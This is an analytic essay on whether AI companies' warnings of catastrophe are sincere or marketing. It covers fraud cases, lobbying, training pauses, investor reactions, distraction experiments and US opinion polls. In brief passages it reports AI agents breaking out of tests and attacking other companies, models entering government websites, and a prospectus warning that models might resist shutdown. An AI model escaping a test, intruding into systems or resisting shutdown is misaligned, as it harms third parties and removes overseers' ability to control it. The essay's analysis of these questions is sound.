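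These penalties were small, and both cases mainly concerned advertising rather than large losses. The case of Nate, a shopping app, is more serious. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million from investors by promising that AI could complete a purchase on any shopping website without human help. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him. The indictment alleges that he claimed automation rates above 90% when the true rate was effectively zero, that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand, and that he restricted employees' access to the automation figures. A court has to test these allegations, but they are specific enough that records of each purchase could confirm or refute them.

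In January 2025 the SEC issued an order against Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had told investors that its product eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human help. The case falls between those of Nate and the Amazon shops because the speech recognition existed, but Presto misstated how well the system worked without people. For a time Presto also used another company's technology without disclosing it. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because the company cooperated and was short of money.

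Such cases establish that some companies lie about AI to raise money, win clients or sell shares, but not how common this is. Regulators pursue the cases they discover and expect to win, and exaggerations vague enough to be legal never reach court. Even a complete count of cases would therefore be a poor estimate of AI washing, and a worse estimate of how much of the industry has no real technology behind it. In January 2025, three months before the charges against Saniger, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that did much of what Nate's investors had paid for. It was slow and made mistakes, but it could fill a basket on a shopping website and hand control back to the user for the payment details.

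## Company records on warnings of catastrophe

Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI and also warn that it could escape human control. Many critics think the warnings are part of the marketing. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects this charge. He reports that its most popular version is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they should restrain, rather than the distraction claim or the idea that danger makes a product sound powerful. In this version, lawmakers may shut everyone else out if they come to believe that only a few large companies can handle AI safely.

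### What each explanation predicts

Critics who call a company's warnings a sales pitch can easily make the charge impossible to refute. If the company supports strict rules, they can say it wants to exclude rivals, and if it opposes such rules, they can say it never meant its warnings. A fair test requires stating beforehand what the record should look like if the warnings are a sales pitch, if they are sincere, and if they are both sincere and good for business.

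| | A sales pitch | Sincere | Sincere and convenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns first? | Companies with AI to sell | People with no AI to sell | People with no AI to sell; companies join in later |
| What do the warnings cost the company? | Little or nothing | Sales or time, even when rivals don't follow | Something, but rarely its place in the race |
| How do investors react? | They are pleased | They worry about lost revenue | It varies |
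| Which rules does the company support? | Rules that burden rivals more | Rules that also bind the company itself | Strict rules, shaped to suit the company |

The last column allows for almost anything, so a good match with it means less than a good match with either of the others.

A request for regulation is weak evidence of sincerity if insincere companies would make it almost as often as sincere ones. An act that really was costly to the company can be much stronger evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of sincere companies would accept a costly delay that their rivals did not share, but only 5% of insincere ones would. Someone who started at even odds should then, after seeing a company accept such a delay, put the probability that it is sincere at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or about 86%.

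### Who warned first

I. J. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no AI product to sell when they wrote about the dangers of superhuman AI. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky founded a research institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI, but within a few years he was warning that such a machine could kill everyone. Bostrom made similar arguments in academic papers long before his 2014 book.

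Two of the executives who now warn of catastrophe also did so before they ran AI companies. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a conversation about AI risk between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

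These dates refute the claim that AI companies invented the warnings to promote their products, though companies may have found a use for the warnings later. Those who gave the early warnings also had some financial interest, since Yudkowsky's institute depended on donations from people who shared his fears. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer the charge that safety research is a scheme to collect money by arguing that humanity would be better off for having considered the problem, even if it proved easy and the researchers lost their jobs. That argument defends the research but doesn't address the researchers' motives. A better answer is that many of these researchers could have earned far more by building AI.

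For some people, fear of AI became a reason to build it. The founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a 2010 conference held by Yudkowsky's institute. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. He may have been sincere, but the argument was also convenient for someone who wanted to start an AI company.

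The one-sentence statement of May 2023 is harder to explain as salesmanship. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, but so did many professors and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who were not selling AI. Hinton left Google that month, after a decade there, to speak freely.

Others risked or gave up money when they left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, objects that Coxon's warning was less spontaneous than it looked, because a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. The firm's involvement shows that Coxon wanted to be heard, but a sincere person would want that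 too.

### What the companies asked lawmakers for

OpenAI's record in Europe supports the critics. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to license large AI providers. A month later, Time published documents obtained from the European Commission about OpenAI's lobbying on the European Union's AI Act. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and that the Act should not automatically classify general-purpose AI as high-risk, a category with heavy duties. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not automatically classify it as high-risk, but added lighter duties for developers of such models.

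OpenAI's positions don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can fear future systems and consider GPT-3 harmless. But together they would have led to strict rules for systems nobody had built and mild rules for the product OpenAI was already selling. According to Bristow and colleagues, one benefit of talking about extinction is that a company can appear to call for regulation while avoiding it for "lesser" technologies.

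In 2024, California's Senate Bill 1047 tested more directly whether AI companies would accept rules meant to prevent catastrophes. Its main provisions covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of those models would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that such rules should be national. Anthropic first asked for changes, including an end to the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it.

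If OpenAI had wanted regulatory capture, it should have liked this bill. Smaller companies objected that the bill would still hurt them, because large developers who feared lawsuits would stop giving away models for others to build on. That would have helped OpenAI, which sold access to its models. Its opposition is better evidence that it did not want to be restricted, whatever its executives believed about the danger. Anthropic's conduct fits the "sincere and convenient" column well, since the company weakened a law that would bind it and then gave the law cautious support.

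The companies' political money went to opposing sides in the dispute over AI rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees, in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another major backer. The network wants light national rules for AI, while its opponents want states to keep the right to set their own safeguards. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes this dispute as central to the election spending.

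Anthropic and Amodei helped fund the rival group, Public First, which promotes stricter regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending on the 2026 midterm elections at more than $63 million, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a primary in the state after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won, but Leading the Future had chosen many safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that by late October a backlash in both parties had led AI-funded committees to change their tactics.

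This spending is evidence against a single industry plot. It also shows that attributing any one position to "OpenAI" is imprecise. Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million but withdrew a planned second $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported. On November 30 Brockman and Altman proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

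On the same day, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and evaluators inside each leading company. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model's training or release, and he wanted each company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. So far the companies have only the voluntary accord they signed at the White House on September 29, which leaves them to police themselves.

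A company risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", so a company could request strict rules in 2026 with little chance that they would be enacted. But if the warnings were meant to win support in Washington, they were working badly. Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, a Bulgarian summary of Axios reporting, describes how even lawmakers who favour AI had lost patience with executives who promise prosperity and warn of extinction at the same time. Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of causing panic.

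Critics there also noticed that Anthropic's draft safety bill would let national rules override state ones, a policy the company had previously opposed. Anthropic answered that it would accept this only if the national standards were strict enough. Its sincerity will be easier to judge if Congress ever offers weak national rules in exchange for cancelling strong state ones.

### Regulatory capture and the people who allege it

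David Sacks, a venture capitalist then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had recently endorsed a new safety law in California, while Sacks wanted light national rules and feared that slow approvals would let China win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring profile, traces his suspicion to May 2025.

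His economic argument is sound but limited. Audits and tests cost about the same for a large company as for a small one. If they cost $20 million a year, the expense would be negligible for Anthropic, which reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but a start-up with sales of $10 million would have to close. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small developers, as California's bill largely did. Sacks argues that Amodei's plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Safety advocates reply, as Ya Libnan notes, that a small model anyone can download and alter may be dangerous too. An exemption that prevents regulatory capture may therefore leave some dangerous models unregulated. Rules can also favour large companies when the people who proposed them meant well, so finding capture is not evidence that anyone plotted it.

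Sacks doesn't claim the dangers are fiction. In 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said Anthropic exaggerated them without evidence. More recently he said that training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, was a "recipe for Frankenstein".

Other accusers have different aims. Wilcox defends open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and argues that Anthropic fears them because it sells access to a closed one. Jensen Huang, who calls the doomsday scenarios unfounded, heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. Gil Luria, who analyses technology shares at D.A. Davidson, has no obvious stake in the policy. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage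 regulation, control its content and so prevent competition.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, wants more attention to dangers that already exist. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), she points out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. Surveys and experiments could test whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from such dangers. Her remedy would be to regulate companies' current activities more, while Sacks and Wilcox want less regulation of what companies may do in the future. People who agree that the warnings are self-serving can therefore disagree completely about what to do.

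### Pauses, delays and a withdrawn pledge

People have suspected since at least 2019 that AI companies hold products back as a form of advertising. That February, OpenAI said it would not release the full version of GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and the announcement brought enormous publicity. In March OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft promised it $1 billion. OpenAI released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This sequence fits the theory that the warning was a sales pitch, although Alexander describes Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, as anxious about releases to the point of paranoia.

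Anthropic's withdrawn pledge is the critics' best evidence from 2026. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change can be defended sincerely, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But every company in the race can use that argument at any time, so a promise with this exception restrains them very little.

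Later that year both companies slowed down in some ways. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies. It then resumed training, but in late September it paused training of its most advanced models again. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The halt probably cost OpenAI some sales, but fewer than if GPT-6 Astra had not already been available. Even if nobody at a company believed AI could cause human extinction, the company would also have good reason to hold back a product that acts without permission, just as carmakers recall cars with bad brakes because they fear accidents and lawsuits.

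Anthropic stated in its filing for investors that it had limited the release of Mythos because the model could attack computer systems, and that this may have reduced its short-term revenue. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by waiting six weeks while its rivals continued.

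There are several reasons to discount that figure. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) mentions a note in which Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects continue during the delay. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, progress that used to take twelve months would take six, or seven and a half with the delay. On the other hand, even if the delay hardly changes its schedule, Anthropic is making a sacrifice by moving dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

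*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, argues that Anthropic's delay in pretraining a new model is hard to verify, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. The article also points out that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and had listed this among the risks to its business. It takes this as a sign that the company began presenting a risk as leadership after its shares started trading. But the earlier disclosure also makes the delay more believable, given the penalties for misleading investors. Outsiders can also check more than the article acknowledges, since Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff, and has promised to admit permanent evaluators.

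If every leading company had to wait 60 to 90 days after each new model, the company in front would keep its place, whereas a company that waits voluntarily risks losing it. Amodei's own delay is therefore better evidence of his sincerity than his request for a law, although the law would do more to slow AI down.

If fear helped sell AI, companies should be quick to publicise dangerous things their models have done. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, but Google didn't disclose this until September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Critics in Washington say Anthropic was slow to report that its models had entered government websites, which the company denies. Someone who sees the warnings as marketing could reply that companies like to talk about a powerful future AI but dislike admitting that their current product has hacked someone. That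 is plausible, but it is a narrower claim than that fear sells AI.

### How investors reacted

Amodei first called for a slower pace on Saturday, September 12, and Altman quickly agreed. On Monday Nvidia's shares fell about 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%. SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, lost about 11%. But Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 1% to 2% that morning, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Luria argued that they rose because, if progress slowed, they could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had. Shares in software companies such as Adobe and Workday also rose, according to International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*, perhaps because slower AI progress would threaten their products less.

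The day is a poor test of whether warnings help the companies that give them, though investors as a group were clearly not pleased. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded. SoftBank's fall may partly reflect Altman's statement that OpenAI would not go public that year. Oil had also risen above $108 a barrel, and investors expected higher interest rates. International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development* notes that Nvidia was reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so the warning had apparently not deterred Nvidia from considering the investment, even though it hurt the company.

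Anthropic's share sale came closer to a direct test. The company warned buyers in its filing that its models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and might resist shutdown. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were then on offer. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and the shares closed their first day, November 19, at $97.17, 17% above the sale price. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant* describes an earlier letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that people whose pensions follow a stock index would soon own these shares without choosing to.

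The sale shows that the warning did not scare investors away, but not that it attracted them. Fast-growing revenue is enough to explain the demand. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had reached a similar value in June with a much shorter list of risks. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) explains that US law requires companies to tell buyers what could go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence of sincerity. Companies may be sued for leaving out a risk but rarely for listing too many, so lawyers would probably have recommended much of the section whatever Amodei believed.

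On November 30, the day Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%. This looks like the sales-pitch explanation's clearest success. Economists who study such events try to separate the news from everything else by calculating

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β measures how strongly it follows the market, both estimated from its past. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few for a useful estimate. Tech Trenches also points out that the index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track them to buy regardless of the essay. The shares were up about 7% in the morning and more than twice that at the end of the day, when those funds had to buy. Some of the rise may still have come from investors who welcomed the delay. At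 the least, investors did not treat six weeks as a serious loss, which makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice.

### Conduct and motive

The theory that the warnings are simply a sales pitch fits the record badly on who warned first and only partly on lobbying, costs and investors. Sincere belief combined with self-interest fits better, but that explanation predicted so little that almost any record would have fit it. Company records can't narrow down the motives much further because they show what a company did, and people with different motives often do the same thing. Anthropic may have delayed its model because Amodei fears losing control of it. It may also have wanted to keep employees who had joined for its safety mission, or to answer growing criticism from the AI safety community, which Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It could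 have had all three motives at once.

People in the same company can also want different things. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of a 2017 meeting at OpenAI, where an adviser hired by Amodei proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. The adviser recalled that Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is one participant's memory, but it suggests that some people at OpenAI took the danger seriously in private, when they had no customers to impress, and that their concern conflicted with the company's business goals.

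Private messages and minutes would be better evidence than public conduct. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating both companies and can demand these records. If an executive mocked the danger in private but stressed it in public, that would confirm the critics' suspicion about that executive. Messages that matched the public warnings would make deliberate deception unlikely, but they would not rule out self-deception, since an executive whose company benefits from a belief may come to hold it sincerely.

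## Surveys and experiments on the public and on researchers

A company's warning about extinction could draw attention away from the harms AI does now even if the company is sincere. The distraction claim is therefore mainly about how a warning affects its audience, and researchers can test it on readers, lawmakers and newspapers without knowing anyone's motives.

### The steps of the distraction claim

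Critics have mostly made the claim in interviews and opinion pieces, where they had little room to set out its steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from such sources. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
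- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.

A second premise adds that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of talk about extinction occurs, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the growth and the fear of extinction. Executives have also dominated policy in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention to one risk must reduce attention to another. They concede that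 some trade-offs exist. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

The point about ChatGPT is good, because a single product launch explains the timing of both trends. Their answer on how companies frame the discussion is weaker. It relies largely on the examples of Google's chief executive calling an image generator's biased output "unacceptable" and OpenAI allegedly using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety problems. A company can apologise for a faulty product and still prefer lawmakers to talk about the distant future. The reconstruction also makes the critics' task harder than necessary, because its second premise assumes all four effects together, while a critic needs only one that is strong enough. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risk, but readers can check the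 examples for themselves.

### Experiments with headlines

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses beforehand. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nobody could take part twice.

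Hoes and Gilardi had three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem "or be capable of causing" it. Because this question mixed two things, Hoes and Gilardi asked separately in the second study how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study included all three measures. The table shows the estimated effect of reading the headlines about existential risk. An asterisk marks results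 that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same, on a 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same, on a 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
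| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the figures for immediate harm should be negative. Only one is, the fall of 0.42 points in May, and it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051). The correction is reasonable because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects existed, testing each at the 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average.

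The fall in May narrowly missed significance, which does not show that there was no effect, so the repetition in June matters more. The June estimate was +0.11 with an uncorrected P of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% range from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as the one in May is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, which Hoes and Gilardi describe more accurately in the text as no consistent evidence of systematic distraction.

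In the June study, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though one of them is human extinction, which suggests that people use a ten-point scale rather loosely. Participants could also rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them. Someone who gives both an eight may still have time to campaign about only one. The study also tested the effect of five headlines, while the critics object to years of news coverage.

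An earlier experiment by Friedrich (2023), which Häggström summarises, suggests the same. People who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing the problems that AI ethics researchers work on. Häggström considers this result preliminary.

In September 2026, AI executives and former employees filled the news with warnings of catastrophe, which gave the public a longer exposure, though without a control group. In October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll asked Americans about the risks of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% of many lost jobs, 54% of greater inequality and 33% of human extinction. The warnings evidently did not stop people from worrying about nearer dangers.

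### Legislatures, funders and newsrooms

Critics often worry more about institutions than about individual readers. A 2023 Nature editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive". Swoboda and colleagues summarise the editorial as arguing that such talk encourages nations to race each other and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists exclude other voices from policy. In a 2024 blog post, David Thorstad added that political leaders use the subject to cover their failure to deal with present problems.

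Experiments on individual readers can't show whether discussion of superintelligence displaces attention to present harms within governments and funding bodies. Displacement is more likely there than in a reader's mind, because a committee has a limited number of hearings and a funder has a limited budget. A voter may care about biased hiring software as much as ever, but that doesn't help if the minister responsible spends the month's only meeting on AI with executives who want to discuss superintelligence.

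Even so, Häggström points out that attention to AI safety could raise interest in AI's effects generally, and that some of this interest could spill over to AI ethics. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles about AI a month, 60 of them on present harms, and stories about extinction then cut that share to 45%. The paper would have to print at least 134 articles about AI a month to give present harms as much coverage as before.

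In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Erich Grunewald examined several signs of attention to AI ethics and funding for it before and after the two open letters of that spring. According to Häggström, AI ethics gained substantially during the rest of the year. Swoboda and colleagues mention that internet searches grew or held steady and that funders continued to support AI ethics organisations. This is good evidence that AI ethics did not lose attention or funding in absolute terms. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also just appeared, and AI ethics might have gained even more without the letters.

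Critics can also find support in Britain's House of Lords, which, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, disinformation and material showing child abuse. The statement shows that these lawmakers had heard the worry but had not been distracted by it. The article makes a different complaint, that calling extinction the most important risk reflects the fears of wealthy countries and leaves out harm people in poorer ones already suffer. Counting legislative hearings wouldn't settle that complaint, because it is about whose interests matter.

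*WHO and artificial intelligence* cites a finding that policy documents alternate between "strong" narratives, such as superintelligence, and "weak" ones about particular applications. The strong narratives don't seem to have completely displaced the weak ones, but the finding doesn't show whether the balance changed. A better test would compare how much time legislatures spent on bias or surveillance before and after the letters, in countries with heavy press coverage of the letters and in countries without it.

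### How common the dismissal is

The available polls, mostly from the United States, each cover only part of the dismissal. A pollster could measure the whole by asking the same people about all three of its claims.

Talker Research, a commercial pollster, came closest to testing the capability claim when it asked 2,000 American internet users in March 2026 whether AI had lived up to the abilities they had heard about. According to Scripps News' *More than half of Americans are 'getting tired of hearing' about AI*, 30% thought it had done so completely, 48% thought it had partly, 17% thought it had not yet but might, and 6% thought it never would. The question is an imperfect test, because people who had heard modest claims about AI could say it had met them without thinking it very capable. The sample also left out people without internet access, who may be more dismissive.

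Many more people think the industry spends too much. In a February 2026 survey, YouGov (2026) found that a majority of Americans considered companies' investment in AI excessive and that 58% had little or no trust in AI, though people can hold either view without thinking AI is weak.

Opinions of AI depend on which of its effects people are asked about. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but 19% expected a positive effect on the economy. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but half called it good for them personally.

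The fiction claim is easier to test, because pollsters asked about human extinction repeatedly in September and October 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish report, report different parts of the same survey of 2,064 adults by Politico and the research firm Public First. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll instead approached the subject by asking about concern.

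| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First (The Blaze, Interia) | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | Almost certain to happen 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small 15%, none 7% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern about a possible threat to human survival | Concerned 73% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | Risk of human extinction due to AI's growth | High risk 33% |

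The results differ so much largely because of the wording of the questions. People can worry about a danger they consider improbable, just as they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Politico's poll is the most useful because it offered graded answers. In it, 22% of respondents saw a very small risk or none, which is a generous estimate of how many Americans accept the fiction claim. But the interviews began on September 13, a day after Amodei called for slowing AI down, so fewer people may have dismissed the danger than usual.

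Anyone who holds the full dismissal accepts each of its parts, so it can't be more common than its least popular part. If the 6% in Talker's survey and the 22% in Politico's measured those parts accurately, at most 6% of Americans would hold the dismissal. The questions are rough, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Still, the autocomplete view isn't the baseline among the general public, even if Kagan-Kans is right that it is among left-wing intellectuals.

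### Worry, trust and belief in AI's power

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel, though the wording was slightly different in 2021.

| | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
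| August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

In Pew's surveys, concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release and has hardly changed since, but other pollsters found a recent rise. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had worsened after two years of improvement. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in the Gallup survey believed AI does more harm than good, up from 31%. These findings are compatible with Pew's, because people who were already more concerned than excited can become more pessimistic without changing their answer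 to Pew's question.

More experience with AI has not reassured people. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that the share who use AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% over the same year. Just over half of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they expected, and only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by October, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many felt the same about protecting workers.

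Only 27% of people in the Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. People who dismiss AI treat distrust of the companies as a reason to disbelieve their warnings, but most Americans seem both to distrust the companies and to fear what they are building.

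In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, a record 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The rise may not reflect a real change in opinion, because chance alone can produce a difference of almost four points between samples of this size.

If the capability claim supports the fiction claim, people who think AI is weak should also fear it less. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, offers the most relevant comparison. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, while age and party made little difference. This fits the idea that belief in AI's power increases fear. But people may expect job losses without thinking AI is capable, because they may expect employers to believe exaggerated sales claims. A pollster could separate the two beliefs by asking people how well AI can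 do a particular difficult task, and then how much they fear AI.

### What people think a chatbot does

Critics often worry that the public mistakes chatbots for minds. A survey of 2,301 American adults in August 2025 suggests that a different mistake is more common. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked what an AI system is doing when it answers a question, and Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed the data:

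- 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database".
- 28% chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned".
- 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

Mishra counts only the second answer as correct. It is the best of the four, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, and some chatbots do search the web before they answer. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing that answer. Only about half of all respondents knew that AI can make things up.

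Most Americans therefore don't know the critics' favourite fact about language models. People who picture a database may also think AI will never do anything impressive, but for a different reason, which experiments on how models process text would not address. They may also trust chatbots too much, as Mishra fears, because they think someone has checked the answers. Searchlight's published data also cover attitudes to AI, so it should be possible to find out whether the 28% are less afraid than the rest.

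### What divides the researchers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% did safety research. Each rated nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The table shows five of the statements.

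| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
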